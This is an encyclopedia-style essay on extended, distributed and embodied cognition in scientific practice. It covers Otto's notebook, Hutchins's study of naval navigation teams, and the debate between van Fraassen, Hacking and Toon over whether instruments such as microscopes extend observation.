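# Distributed and situated cognition in science: instruments, laboratories and scientific agency

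## What it means for thinking to depend on body, tools and surroundings

Distributed and situated cognition are a group of approaches in cognitive science and philosophy that explain thinking by looking beyond the brain to the body, tools, other people and the places where people work. They developed in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly in opposition to the older view that thinking is computation over symbols inside one person's head. Scientific research is an obvious place to test these approaches, since a physicist seldom discovers anything by reflection alone. She uses detectors, graphs, computers, notebooks and colleagues. Nobody disputes that she depends on them, but philosophers disagree about what kind of dependence it is. The equipment may only help her think, or it may be part of the thinking. In a large laboratory, it may even be a mistake to look for a single thinker.

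As Toon (2014) points out in *Friends at last?*, "cognitive" in this literature refers to processes such as perception, memory and reasoning, whether or not their results are rational or true.

Four of the approaches, which hold that cognition is embodied, embedded, extended or enactive, are together called 4E cognition. Embodied cognition is the view that the body's structure and movement shape or partly make up thinking. In *Enaction, imagination, and insight*, the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins mentions biochemists who reason about a complex molecule by using their own bodies to imagine the stresses among its parts. Enactive cognition is the view that cognition is an organism's active, skilled engagement with its world rather than the building of inner pictures of it. Hutchins's example is James Watson and Francis Crick, who spent hours cutting stiff cardboard models of pieces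 of DNA and found the double helix by fitting them together. On an enactive reading, fitting the cardboard together was itself the act of discovery, but someone who believes in inner pictures can reply that the cardboard helped Watson to form one.

Embedded cognition is the view that thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings but takes place inside the person. Extended cognition is the view that tools outside the body can be literal parts of a person's cognitive processes. The philosopher Ronald Giere applied first one view and then the other to the same example. In the mid-1980s he spent a lot of time at Indiana University's cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Physicists there laid one sheet of graph paper over another on a light table to judge by eye how well a predicted curve fitted the data. Giere at first took the embedded view, that such pictures help scientists organize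 what they know but the judging happens in their heads. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he took the extended view, that the scientist and the sheets together are the system that produces the judgment, although he had learned nothing new about the light table.

The distributed cognition approach takes as its unit of study a cognitive system, meaning a group of people and artifacts whose organized activity performs a cognitive task. Applied to the cyclotron, it treats the accelerator, detectors, computers and everyone working on the experiment as one such system.

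Accepting one of these views does not commit anyone to the others. Someone who holds that cognition is embedded can agree that the physicists would do badly without their graph paper, and still hold that the paper only affects their thinking and is not part of it. Taking the paper away would spoil the physicists' judgment on either view, so removing it cannot settle which view is right, a point that critics of extended cognition have stressed. Similarly, the embodied view counts the hands and posture as part of cognition, but not a pocket calculator. Giere accepts distributed cognition but sees no need to attribute a mind to the cyclotron.

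### Otto's notebook and the parity principle

The best-known argument for extended cognition, in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998), starts from the computer game Tetris, in which a player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape in imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who worked out these times, also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work would seem to be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job by the same sort of computation, and differs only in being outside the skull. Treating that difference as decisive would assume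 that thinking must happen inside the skull, which is the claim in dispute.

This reasoning relies on the parity principle, under which a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head. Location is therefore not a reason to deny that a process is cognitive. The principle does not define what makes a process cognitive, so two people who disagree about that can both accept the principle and still classify cases differently.

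Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from cognitive processes to beliefs, which they hold can also lie partly outside the body. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to record what he learns. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what stored memory does for her. They then imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inward, but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes something different from Otto.

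An opponent can answer that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address itself when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this is needlessly complicated. It adds a step about the notebook to every explanation of what Otto does, just as always mentioning Inga's beliefs about her own memory would make explanations of what she does clumsier. The case for Otto's belief therefore rests largely on the simplicity of the explanation, and an opponent who accepts the extra step can still deny that Otto has the belief.

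Not every written record qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list the features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.

They add a fourth criterion, that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but they leave open whether belief requires this. Access need not be perfect. Otto cannot consult his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but Inga cannot consult her memory when she is asleep or very drunk, and nobody concludes that her beliefs come and go. In the 1990s, they thought the internet would fail several of the criteria for most people.

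Scientific equipment meets these conditions unevenly. A field notebook that a biologist has carried for years comes close to Otto's notebook. A physicist who uses a shared accelerator for a few days does not have it constantly available, and a careful experimenter calibrates an instrument before trusting it, so she does not automatically endorse its readings. But these conditions apply to standing beliefs, and Clark and Chalmers require less of cognitive processes. They say that a memory module plugged into the brain only when needed would take part in thinking for as long as it was plugged in. An instrument could therefore be part of a scientist's reasoning during an experiment without storing any of the scientist's beliefs afterwards.

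### Multiplying 456 by 789

Long multiplication with pen and paper is one of the ordinary cases that Clark and Chalmers mention in passing. Giere works through an instance, which he takes from research on neural networks by James McClelland, David Rumelhart and their colleagues in the 1980s. Few people can multiply 456 by 789 in their heads. On paper a schoolchild can do it:

```
      456
    × 789
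   ------
     4104
    3648
   3192
   ------
   359784
```

The work divides as follows.

| Step | Memory supplies | Hand and eye | The written figures hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 9 | 6 × 9 = 54, 5 × 9 = 45, 4 × 9 = 36 | Write the digits from right to left, adding in what was carried | 4104 |
| Multiply by 8 | 6 × 8 = 48, 5 × 8 = 40, 4 × 8 = 32 | Do the same, starting one column further left | 3648, standing for 36,480 |
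| Multiply by 7 | 6 × 7 = 42, 5 × 7 = 35, 4 × 7 = 28 | Do the same, starting two columns further left | 3192, standing for 319,200 |
| Add | Sums of single digits, such as 4 + 6 + 9 = 19 | Work down each column, from right to left | 359,784 |

In the first row, the person writes the 4 of 54 and carries the 5, then adds 5 to 45 to get 50, writes the 0 and carries another 5, and finally adds 5 to 36 to get 41. The person never has to recall more than the product of two single digits, and the whole calculation uses only nine such products. The result, 4104, stays on the paper while the person works on the next row. Because a figure's column fixes its size, the person can multiply by 8 instead of 80.

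Giere concludes that the person and the written figures together do the multiplying. The parity principle gives a reason to agree with him. If a prodigy did the whole calculation by picturing the same columns, we would call the picturing part of the prodigy's thinking, and the columns on paper do the same job. A defender of embedded cognition will say that the ink does nothing until somebody reads it, and that the reader did all the multiplying and adding. But even on that account, the reader did a series of one-digit calculations in a fixed order and never multiplied two three-digit numbers in a single step.

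### Fixing the position of a ship

When the same division of work involves several people and more equipment, it becomes distributed cognition in the full sense. The standard study of it, Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), took place at sea. Hutchins boarded a US Navy ship in 1980 to study the crew who ran its steam plant, but became absorbed in the navigation team's work when he visited the bridge. He began a proper study in 1984, while working for a Navy research laboratory in San Diego. He used cognitive ethnography, which involves observing and interviewing people at length in their workplace to find out how they do cognitive tasks there. He set out to study the thinking of individuals and saw only after his first period at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a group.

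The ship in the book, an amphibious helicopter carrier, goes by the invented name *Palau*. On most ships one person does the navigating in open water. Near port, Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, explain, the work can outrun any individual, and a team takes over. The team on the *Palau* numbered up to ten, and it repeated one procedure, the fix cycle, about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of the book, and Toon describe how it goes:

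1. In the pilothouse the plotter, who works on the chart, and the recorder, who keeps the log, choose three landmarks on shore. They pass the names by telephone to two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship.
2. At an announced moment the bearing takers find the landmarks through an alidade, a sight with a hairline and a gyrocompass scale. Each reads off the bearing, which is the landmark's compass direction from the ship, as a string of three digits.
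3. They report the digits over the telephone. The recorder writes them in the log and repeats them aloud.
4. The plotter sets the arm of a hoey, a special protractor, to the first bearing, lays it on the chart and draws a line through the landmark. The ship must be somewhere on that line.
5. The plotter does the same for the other two bearings. The three lines make a small triangle, which marks the ship's position, and the plotter projects the ship's course from there. Another crew member has meanwhile measured the depth of the water.

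Two lines would be enough to fix a position. The third serves as a check, because a wrong bearing visibly enlarges the triangle. Seifert and Hutchins recorded surprisingly high rates of error in the teams they watched, yet the teams caught nearly all the errors before they left the room. People with different tasks notice different mistakes. A bearing taker may see only three digits on a scale and miss an absurd bearing, whereas the plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction. Plotters have usually worked as bearing takers, so the person who finds the error tends to know how it happened, though nobody seems to have planned this.

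Hutchins analyses the cycle using three levels that David Marr devised for cognitive systems in general. The computational level describes the problem and its solution abstractly. If a lighthouse is due east, the ship is somewhere on one east–west line. If a tower is due north, the ship is also on one north–south line, so the two bearings together fix its position at the point where the lines cross. The representational level covers the form in which people put the quantities and the procedure for converting them from one form to the next. On the *Palau*, people use compass degrees, a chart and straight pencil lines. The implementation level covers the people and equipment that physically carry out the procedure, here bearing takers, telephones, a recorder, a plotter and a hoey.

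A comparison with the traditional navigators of Micronesia shows why Hutchins keeps the levels of description apart. They too find a position by combining one-dimensional constraints, so he describes both practices the same way at the level of computation. But the Micronesian navigators have no chart. They think of the canoe as standing still while the water and the islands move past, and they measure progress by the changing bearing of a reference island. Some of their constraints come from sightings of birds, which show how far away land is.

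Hutchins says that the crew and their tools together compute the position. He uses "computation" to mean passing a representation from one medium to another, with a change of form at each step. The direction of a lighthouse becomes the setting of a sight, then three digits, then speech on a telephone line, then ink in the log, then the angle of a protractor's arm, and finally a pencil line that crosses two others. This whole series is the computation. No one person carries out more than part of it, and most of the crew do not know the answer until somebody tells them. On this definition, then, the team with its equipment must be what performs the computation.

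Hutchins also describes the details of the team's work in computing terms. The log is a memory, and also a buffer, because it lets the plotter work at a different pace from the bearing takers. When a chief orders a sailor to speak up if the water gets shallower than 20 fathoms, the team has acquired what programmers call a daemon, a routine that waits for a condition and then acts. Hutchins insists that this is "not a metaphorical extension at all". In his view, the language of symbols and stored records came from watching people work with visible symbols, and psychologists later extended it to the brain. He therefore thinks it fits the team better than it fits any one sailor's mind, and he makes no claim about what kind of computation goes on inside the sailors.

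Hutchins's recordings are good evidence for the division of work but weaker evidence that the thinking itself extends beyond the sailors. Someone who accepts only embedded cognition can describe the same bridge as a room full of thinkers with excellent aids, and no transcript will refute that. Hutchins answers the idea that the tools are aids by arguing, in a passage Bruno Latour quotes in the same symposium, that none of them amplifies any of the user's abilities. Instead, each replaces the user's problem with one that calls for different abilities. With the hoey, the plotter lines up an edge and draws along it rather than doing trigonometry. The plotter gets no better at trigonometry, just as paper does not make anyone better at multiplying large numbers in their head.

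Toon identifies a different limit. The claim that cognition is distributed concerns how a group implements a computation, but it doesn't explain why sailors use compass degrees and charts at all, or how a pencil line comes to mean anything.

Hutchins later came to think that his first analysis had left something out. His example was a shortcut for calculating a ship's speed from two positions taken three minutes apart. A nautical mile is almost 2,000 yards, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. A ship that covers 100 yards in three minutes is therefore making one nautical mile per hour, or one knot, and a ship that covers 1,500 yards is making 15. The navigator spans the last two positions on the chart with dividers, moves the dividers to the yard scale, reads 1,500 and ignores the two zeros. In 1995 Hutchins described this as a representation moving from chart to dividers to scale.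 In his later essay he remarks that such an account covers little of what the eyes do and nothing of what the hands do. Yet a practised navigator may notice from an unusual tension in the fingers that the distance is out of the ordinary, and has to look at the yard scale in a particular way to see a speed there. The distributed description was correct but incomplete, and Hutchins could give it without taking any view on embodied or enactive cognition.

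It is unclear how far findings about a ship's crew apply to laboratories. Fixing a ship's position resembles measurement in many sciences, since it involves instruments, written records, plots and checks for error. But the crew were applying a routine that others had worked out long before. Latour anticipated the objection that what is true of quartermasters might not be true of a Galileo. He replied that historians of science had found that the work behind major discoveries was also distributed across people and instruments. Testing this general claim about discovery requires studies of particular laboratories.

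Otto's notebook and the *Palau*'s chart also suggest two different descriptions of a scientific instrument. Clark and Chalmers begin with a person and extend that person to include the tool, so that Otto himself is a combination of organism and notebook. A telescope, on this view, extends the astronomer's mind. Hutchins begins with a task and includes whatever takes part in it, so the telescope and the astronomer are both components of an observatory. Which description is right, and whether it is the same one for a hand lens as for an accelerator, affects who the agent is. An astronomer whose mind includes a telescope is still the one who observes, and she can answer for what she reports. If the observatory observes, as Hutchins's literal way of speaking about systems would suggest, it is harder to say who knows the result. On the *Palau*, the navigator was responsible to the captain for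 a position that no single person had worked out.

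## Instruments as extensions of the scientist's senses

A telescope seems an obvious extension of the eye, but it is less obvious what "extension" means here. The philosopher Paul Humphreys made the idea the theme of *Extending Ourselves* (2004), a book about instruments and scientific computing, in which he distinguishes three ways that a device can enlarge human abilities. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, quotes his definitions:

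- Extrapolation stretches an ability that people already have. Humphreys's examples are the telescope and the microscope, which let us see things too distant or too small for the naked eye. A camera can also gather light from a faint star for hours. The eye does a little of this when it adapts to the dark, but, according to the encyclopedia entry *senses, extension of*, it has to signal to the brain too quickly to do much.
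- Conversion takes something that one sense could pick up and puts it into a form suited to another. A sonar operator can watch echoes on a screen instead of listening to them.
- Augmentation gives people access to features of the world that no human sense detects in their original form. Nobody can feel or see gamma rays, but anyone can hear a Geiger counter click.

Some instruments are hard to classify. Alvarado counts telescopes that detect radiation outside the visible spectrum as extrapolation, because they widen the range of radiation available to us. But the eye does not respond to radio waves at all, so a radio telescope fits the definition of augmentation at least as well.

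Thagard's review of *Extending Ourselves* explains that Humphreys regards instruments as detectors of properties, and thinks we often have good grounds for believing that they detect properties the senses cannot. Humphreys concludes that "scientific epistemology is no longer human epistemology", meaning that the limits of the human body no longer limit scientific knowledge.

None of this requires an instrument to be part of anyone's mind. A crane extends a builder's reach without becoming part of the builder's arm, and a defender of embedded cognition can say the same about a telescope. The stronger claim, that an instrument can literally be part of a scientist's perceptual system, matters in a long dispute about whether anyone has ever seen a bacterium.

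### Van Fraassen's rainbows

Scientific realists hold that science aims at true theories, and that accepting a theory means believing it is at least roughly true, including its claims about things nobody can see. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism holds that accepting a theory requires believing only what it says about things observable by the unaided senses. This view has won few adherents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, but Votsis (2025), in *Grounded empiricism*, still calls it the most influential form of empiricism in recent times.

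Van Fraassen counts an object as observable if a person in the right position would see it with the naked eye, even if nobody is in that position. The moons of Jupiter are observable because a person who travelled close enough would see them. A winged horse is observable too, since anybody could see one if there were any, so calling something observable does not imply that it exists. A bacterium is not observable, because no change of position would make it visible to the naked eye. A biologist who follows van Fraassen can therefore use the theory of bacteria every day and still suspend judgement on whether bacteria exist.

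Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, suggests thinking of a microscope as an engine that creates new things for us to see, namely images, which theories then have to account for. Most people would say that biologists have seen bacteria through microscopes, but he argues that a microscope need not be a window onto a hidden world. He compares its images to rainbows and calls such things public hallucinations. Two people standing apart see a rainbow in different places, and it shifts when they move, so there is no coloured arch in the sky that they are both looking at. But they are not dreaming either, since a camera records the rainbow and it always appears at the same angle, 42 degrees, in relation to the sun and the viewer.

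Some public hallucinations are pictures of real things. A tree's reflection in a lake is one, and we can confirm this by looking at the tree and comparing its position with the reflection's and our own. Van Fraassen thinks we can't check a microscope image of a paramecium, a single-celled organism found in ponds, in this way. He thinks we can't look at the organism independently, so we can only postulate that it and the image are related in the right way. Marc Alspector-Kelly objects that looking directly at a tree also depends on postulated relations, between the tree and the eye.

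Van Fraassen says that nobody is obliged to decide whether the microscope image depicts anything. As Kusch (2015) stresses in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*, he wants to show that this agnosticism is coherent, and does not claim to have refuted realism. His opponents therefore have to show that the agnostic is making some mistake, which takes more than making the existence of bacteria seem likely.

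Paul Teller appealed to what it is like to use a microscope. The user of a spectroscope looks at a spectrogram, but a practised microscopist has no sense of looking at an image and seems to see the paramecium itself. Van Fraassen agrees about the experience but argues that it includes a snap judgement about what is happening, which can be wrong, as when somebody trips over a marmot and takes it for a cat. He also points out that if we send the microscope's output to a projector, we readily say that we are looking at an image on the wall.

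### Hacking and the preposterous coincidence

Ian Hacking had earlier given a different argument, based on how microscopists check their results. Electron microscopes show small dark spots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Fluorescence microscopes, which work on different physical principles, show the same spots in the same arrangement. If the spots were by-products of the equipment, two unrelated processes would have produced the same false picture, which Hacking calls "a preposterous coincidence".

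The agreement between the images does not logically guarantee that the spots are real. Hacking seems to infer that they are real because this would explain the agreement far better than chance would. Such reasoning would be an inference to the best explanation, which van Fraassen rejects as a ground for belief, partly because the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot. Hacking denied that he was making such an inference, but Toon (2014), in *Empiricism for cyborgs*, agrees with the critics who think he was.

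Van Fraassen also offered other explanations of the agreement. Scientists may have adjusted one kind of microscope until its images matched the other's, in which case the two do not provide independent evidence. Or the images may be alike simply because both microscopes were used on the same specimen, which would not make either image accurate. The first explanation applies only where microscopists actually made such adjustments. The second leaves unclear why such different processes would produce the same spots from the specimen, although van Fraassen does not accept that every regularity needs an explanation.

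Hacking had two further arguments. Microscopists can inject fluid into a particular part of a cell while watching it, which strengthens their conviction that the part is there. They can also draw a grid, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see, and find the same grid under the microscope. Hacking says we know that the microscope shows the tiny grid correctly because we made the grid that way. Van Fraassen finds this circular, since the evidence that shrinking preserved the grid comes partly from the microscope. His 1985 reply did not answer the argument about injecting cells.

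Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, judges van Fraassen's reply to be formally correct but "fundamentally unsatisfying". Kusch, who thinks the replies succeed, remarks that they left most readers unmoved, including Hacking. Probably only readers who already trust inference to the best explanation will side with Hacking. A realist who wants to persuade an empiricist therefore needs an argument that does not depend on that inference.

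### The Martian with a microscope in its head

Toon uses the idea of the extended mind to question where van Fraassen places the limits of human perception. Van Fraassen's own account leaves room for this, because he regards the human organism as a kind of measuring apparatus and leaves it to science to discover its limits. He mentions physics and biology, but psychology presumably has something to contribute as well. If perception sometimes runs through equipment outside the body, its limits may not be where van Fraassen puts them.

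The extended perception argument is Toon's argument that an instrument can be part of a scientist's perceptual system, so that what it detects is observed. He sets it out as follows, for an object X and an instrument Y:

1. X is detectable with Y but not with the unaided senses.
2. When the scientist uses Y, it forms part of her perceptual processes. Two considerations support this:
   - If Y were inside the head of a Martian, we would intuitively count it as part of the Martian's perceptual processes.
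   - By the parity principle, Y is then part of the scientist's perceptual processes too, since the only difference is that hers lies outside her head.
3. Therefore X is observable.

Toon asks us to imagine a Martian born with a mechanism in its head equivalent to a human eye and a light microscope together. He thinks we would readily say that the Martian perceives cells. A biologist using a microscope has the same mechanism, except that part of it is outside her head. Unless that difference in location matters, she perceives cells too.

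Toon's argument needs only the conditional claim that a microscope would detect cells if they were as biologists describe them. An agnostic might complain that this assumes there are cells to detect, but something can count as observable without existing, as winged horses do. The conclusion is conditional too. A constructive empiricist who accepts cell biology has to believe in cells, just as one who accepts astronomy has to believe in the moons of Jupiter, but the argument does not prove that cells exist.

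Van Fraassen could also insist that observation means unaided perception, and that perception with a microscope is aided wherever we draw the boundaries of the perceptual system. But if Toon is right, the microscope is part of the biologist's perceptual system, as the lens of her eye is, and is no more an aid to it than the lens. Clark's example of an advanced cochlear implant makes this easier to accept. The implant can include a speech processor outside the body, wired through the scalp to the brain stem. It would be odd to say that the person wearing it only observes signals from a machine and never hears anyone speak.

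The argument has two advantages over earlier ones. It does not appeal to what using a microscope feels like, so van Fraassen's reply to Teller does not apply to it. It also seems to need no inference to the best explanation, only an intuitive judgement about the Martian and the principle that location does not matter. The second advantage is a little fragile, because Clark and Chalmers's case for Otto's belief rested largely on the simplicity of the explanation, and a realist who argued for extended perception in the same way would be using the kind of reasoning that van Fraassen rejects.

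### Maxwell's mutant and Churchland's humanoids

In 1962 Grover Maxwell had already challenged empiricism by imagining a human mutant who could observe ultraviolet radiation or even X-rays. He rejected the idea that some things are unobservable in principle, arguing that with different sense organs we might observe almost anything. Van Fraassen answers that "observable" means observable to us, with the bodies we have, and that we can learn nothing about our abilities from a mutant's.

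Maxwell needed only the possibility of other senses, whereas Toon uses the Martian to reach a conclusion about human beings who already exist. For Toon, a biologist using a microscope has new senses, as Maxwell's mutants do, but hers come from an instrument. Van Fraassen cannot dismiss her as irrelevant to what is observable to us, because she is one of us. Toon can even accept that human perception sets the limits of what we should believe, and dispute only where human perception ends.

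Paul Churchland's 1985 thought experiment comes closer. Churchland imagined a race of humanoids, each born with a living electron microscope over the left eye that projects its image onto a retina like ours. Virus particles would be observable for them, so they could believe in viruses. He then imagined a human strapping on a manufactured electron microscope that works in exactly the same way. Churchland objects that van Fraassen would allow the humanoid to believe in viruses but forbid the human to, although both have the same causal connections to the world and the same experiences.

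Van Fraassen replies that the story conflates two situations. In the first, we accept the humanoids as persons and welcome them into our epistemic community, the group whose abilities determine what counts as observable. "Us" then includes them, so viruses have become observable and there is no double standard. In the second, we do not accept them as persons. They are then creatures whose workings we describe with our theories, and assuming that they detect real viruses would take realism for granted.

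Churchland asked why it matters whether the microscope is inside the perceptual system, as it is for the humanoid, or outside it, as it is for the human. Toon argues that the microscope is part of the human's perceptual system too, so we have already welcomed beings with microscopes in their perceptual systems into the community, or should have. He thinks we failed to notice because we were looking for the equipment inside their heads. If Toon is right, van Fraassen's answer to Churchland commits him to treating what people detect with microscopes as observable.

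### Objections to extended perception

An empiricist could doubt that the Martian sees cells at all, because ordinary vision does not work like a microscope. Hacking himself says that with an ordinary microscope we put together diffracted rays of light instead of seeing by the normal physics of vision. A polarizing microscope shows transparent structures that we would normally miss, and a phase contrast microscope uses differences in brightness to show how strongly different parts of a specimen bend light.

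Toon replies that it doesn't matter whether we say the Martian "sees" cells. It may perceive them in some way that has no human counterpart, and they will still be observable for it. He adds that van Fraassen never disputed that Churchland's humanoids could perceive things we cannot. The reply seems right, since we call a bat's echolocation perception even though it works differently from our sight. But it removes one way of telling perception from other kinds of detection. If perception can work by any physical process, something else has to explain why a microscope belongs to a perceptual system and a smoke alarm does not.

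Another objection is that scientific instruments often fail to meet the conditions of constant use and automatic trust that Otto's notebook met. Toon replies that an experienced microscopist who inspects specimens every day may come close to meeting these conditions and, more importantly, that the conditions may not apply to perception. If the Martian could use its microscope eye only when it was rested and well fed, and sometimes doubted what the eye showed, Toon thinks we would still say that it perceives cells whenever it uses the eye.

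That seems a fair judgement about the Martian, and human eyes also get tired and sometimes mislead us. But dropping the conditions creates a problem, as Toon acknowledges, because they kept the extended mind from including everything a person happens to use. Without them, a visitor who looks briefly through a school microscope has, for that moment, a different perceptual system from the people queuing behind.

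The hardest objection for Toon concerns persons. The answer to van Fraassen needs us to have accepted persons who include microscopes into our epistemic community, and this does not follow from the fact that we certainly accept people who use them. Clark and Chalmers do count the notebook as part of Otto himself, and even suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. But a reader could accept their account of Otto's memory without accepting the further claim that the notebook is part of him.

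Toon points out that van Fraassen allows the community to change. Humans may mutate, or we may decide to count other animals or extraterrestrials as persons. Van Fraassen describes such decisions as ideological or moral and says little about how to make them, so he states no rule that would either exclude extended persons or require including them. If membership is a matter of decision, facts about how perception works cannot settle it alone, and an empiricist could refuse to admit extended persons without disputing any psychological findings. Toon recognizes that the dispute between realists and empiricists may depend on questions about personhood that his argument leaves open.

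### What the argument leaves open about realism

Realists and constructive empiricists disagree about how far observation reaches and about whether we should confine our beliefs to what is observable. Toon's argument addresses only the reach of observation. Someone persuaded by it could still refuse to believe in anything that no instrument lets us perceive. Toon calls this position an empiricism for cyborgs. It keeps van Fraassen's rule about belief but counts much more of the world as observable.

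The argument also doesn't show that an instrument is reliable. Our eyes are part of our perceptual system and are still subject to illusions, so a microscope could be part of that system and still produce spots that correspond to nothing in the specimen. Biologists would need the checks that Hacking describes, such as comparing images from different microscopes and interfering with the specimen, whether or not the microscope is part of their perceptual system.

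### From the eyepiece to the computed image

The argument is most convincing for a light microscope with an eyepiece. Light passes through the specimen and the lenses into the eye, and the biologist looks at no intermediate object. It is easy to imagine the same arrangement inside a head, because it amounts to an eye with extra lenses. Someone who accepts that a person sees through spectacles and through a magnifying glass will find it hard to say at which lens the seeing stops. Van Fraassen accepts that "observable" is vague but holds that a vague term can still mark a distinction. But if the parity principle holds, he needs a reason not to count what we see only through a microscope as observable.

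Unlike a light microscope, an electron microscope uses a beam of electrons, which the eye cannot detect. The electrons have to strike a fluorescent screen or a detector connected to a monitor, and the biologist looks at the screen. Van Fraassen groups both microscopes together as producers of rainbow-like images, but his own classification suggests a sharper contrast between them. He says that when a microscope feeds a monitor, we see a picture, which is a real thing like a painting or a photograph.

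If the detector inside the Martian sends its signals straight to the Martian's nerves, we will readily say that the Martian perceives viruses. But a laboratory electron microscope doesn't work that way. A faithful copy would have a small lit screen inside the Martian's head and an inner eye looking at it. It is much less obvious that such a creature perceives viruses, rather than pictures from which it learns about viruses. Churchland avoided this difficulty by having his humanoids' microscopes project directly onto a retina.

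A defender of extended perception can reply that ordinary vision also has intermediate stages, such as the image on the retina. But nobody looks at their own retina, whereas a biologist looks at the screen, measures it, and can print the picture for a colleague who was never in the room. People's intuitions about screens also waver. Someone who watched a football match live on television may say that they saw the goal, then that they only saw it on television. Toon's argument depends on our judging the Martian case without hesitation, but many people would hesitate about screens. A realist about viruses may therefore have to rely instead on Hacking's comparison of different microscopes and the inference that van Fraassen rejects.

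The case for calling an instrument an extension of the senses is weaker still for a radio telescope whose image is computed. Moving closer would let an observer see Jupiter's moons unaided, but not the cold hydrogen gas between the stars, which gives off radio waves but no visible light. An array of radio dishes records how closely the signals arriving at each pair of dishes match. A computer then works backwards from many of these measurements to a map of the sky that could have produced them. The measurements have gaps, so many different maps would fit, and the software picks one using assumptions, such as that the sky is mostly dark with some bright points. Astronomers choose these assumptions and can process the same recordings again months later with different ones.

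A process can involve computation and still be perception. The human visual system also fills in gaps, such as the blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But astronomers choose how to fill the gaps in their maps, compare several methods and defend their choice to colleagues, whereas we do not choose how our brains fill the blind spot. This makes the astronomers' process look more like reasoning than seeing. Someone who believes in extended cognition could still say that the computer is part of the astronomers' thinking. That would not be enough for Toon's purpose, because van Fraassen limits belief to what people can perceive and has never accepted that reasoning makes a thing observable.

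The astronomers may not even need to look at a map, since software can turn the recordings directly into a list of positions and brightnesses. According to *Empiricism Without the Senses*, a study of seventeenth-century optics, Kepler and Galileo already thought of the new optical instruments as replacing the senses rather than extending them. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Experience generalized* that human sight was always the wrong standard for a microscope. He thinks experience gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection to the thing studied, which instruments can now provide without any human sense organ. A realist who agrees can defend radio astronomy without claiming that anyone perceives the hydrogen. Van Fraassen could reply that we know about the physical connection only through the theories in question.

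## Bodily skill and active engagement in research

Scientists still have to interpret the images that computers produce, and researchers who film them doing so find that they use their hands a great deal. The embodied and enactive approaches both treat this as important, but for different reasons. The embodied view allows for inner pictures alongside the body's contribution. DeSutter and Stieff (2017), in *Teaching students to think spatially through embodied actions*, even call embodiment a brain-based phenomenon, in which the brain reuses its systems for movement and sensation to simulate part of the physical world. Enactivists do not posit any such inner model.

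A chemist who holds her hands in the shape of a molecule can be an example of embodied cognition whether or not she also pictures the molecule in her mind. Her case supports the enactive view only if she could do the same reasoning without the mental picture.

### Watching scientists' hands

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which parts of a brain are active by tracking changes in blood oxygen. For *I See What You Are Saying*, Alač and Hutchins (2004) spent nine months observing fifteen people in three laboratories to find out how scientists come to understand fMRI images. They recorded eight hours of video, held interviews and read the laboratories' documents. They analysed in detail one lesson in which an advanced graduate student taught a first-year student to find the visual areas of a brain on a coloured map.

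The person in the scanner had watched a flickering ring that repeatedly spread outwards from the centre of view. Nerve cells that respond to the centre became active before those that respond to the edge, and the colours on the map showed when each patch was active. Someone with a trained eye can use the colours to find where each visual area represents the centre of view. To find the borders between areas, researchers need a second recording, made with a rotating wedge. They have to repeat the work for every brain because the areas vary in size and position from person to person.

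The newcomer could not yet see any of this. His teacher told him that finding maps in noisy data took training, while moving her spread hands about nine times from the screen towards her own eyes. She then drew a chart, and they compared it with the image until he said he could see how the areas were organized. Alač and Hutchins conclude that the gestures, speech and drawing together were a cognitive process, not just an accompaniment to one inside the students' heads. They chose the lesson because teaching makes a laboratory's practices explicit, and they report the same pattern across people and laboratories. But teachers gesture partly to make themselves understood, so it is hard to tell from a lesson whether gestures also help the person making them.

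Ochs, Gonzales and Jacoby (1996), in *When I come down I'm in the domain state*, studied how physicists interpret their own results using talk, gestures and graphs. In the remark quoted in the title, "come down" means to fall in temperature, and the "domain state" is one in which a magnetic material divides into regions magnetized in different directions. The physicist says "I" although the material is what cools and changes state. The linguists argue that the grammar, gestures and graph together create a figure who is both the scientist and the thing studied, and that this helps colleagues understand one another and reach a working consensus.

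*Down to the wire* (Ochs and Jacoby, 1997) suggests why a working consensus matters. It draws on six months of videotaped observation in a university physics laboratory, including two rounds of preparation for conference talks. As a conference approached, the physicists preparing a talk together usually still disagreed about some of their findings. They settled on a common account of the physics while deciding what to say, show and leave out.

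Physicists who say "I" when talking about a magnet may be using shorthand, just as a driver can say "I'm out of petrol" without imagining that she is a car. Their wording alone therefore doesn't show that they reason by imagining being the magnet. Supporting the embodied view would require evidence that taking the material's place helped a physicist reach a conclusion she would otherwise have missed or reached more slowly.

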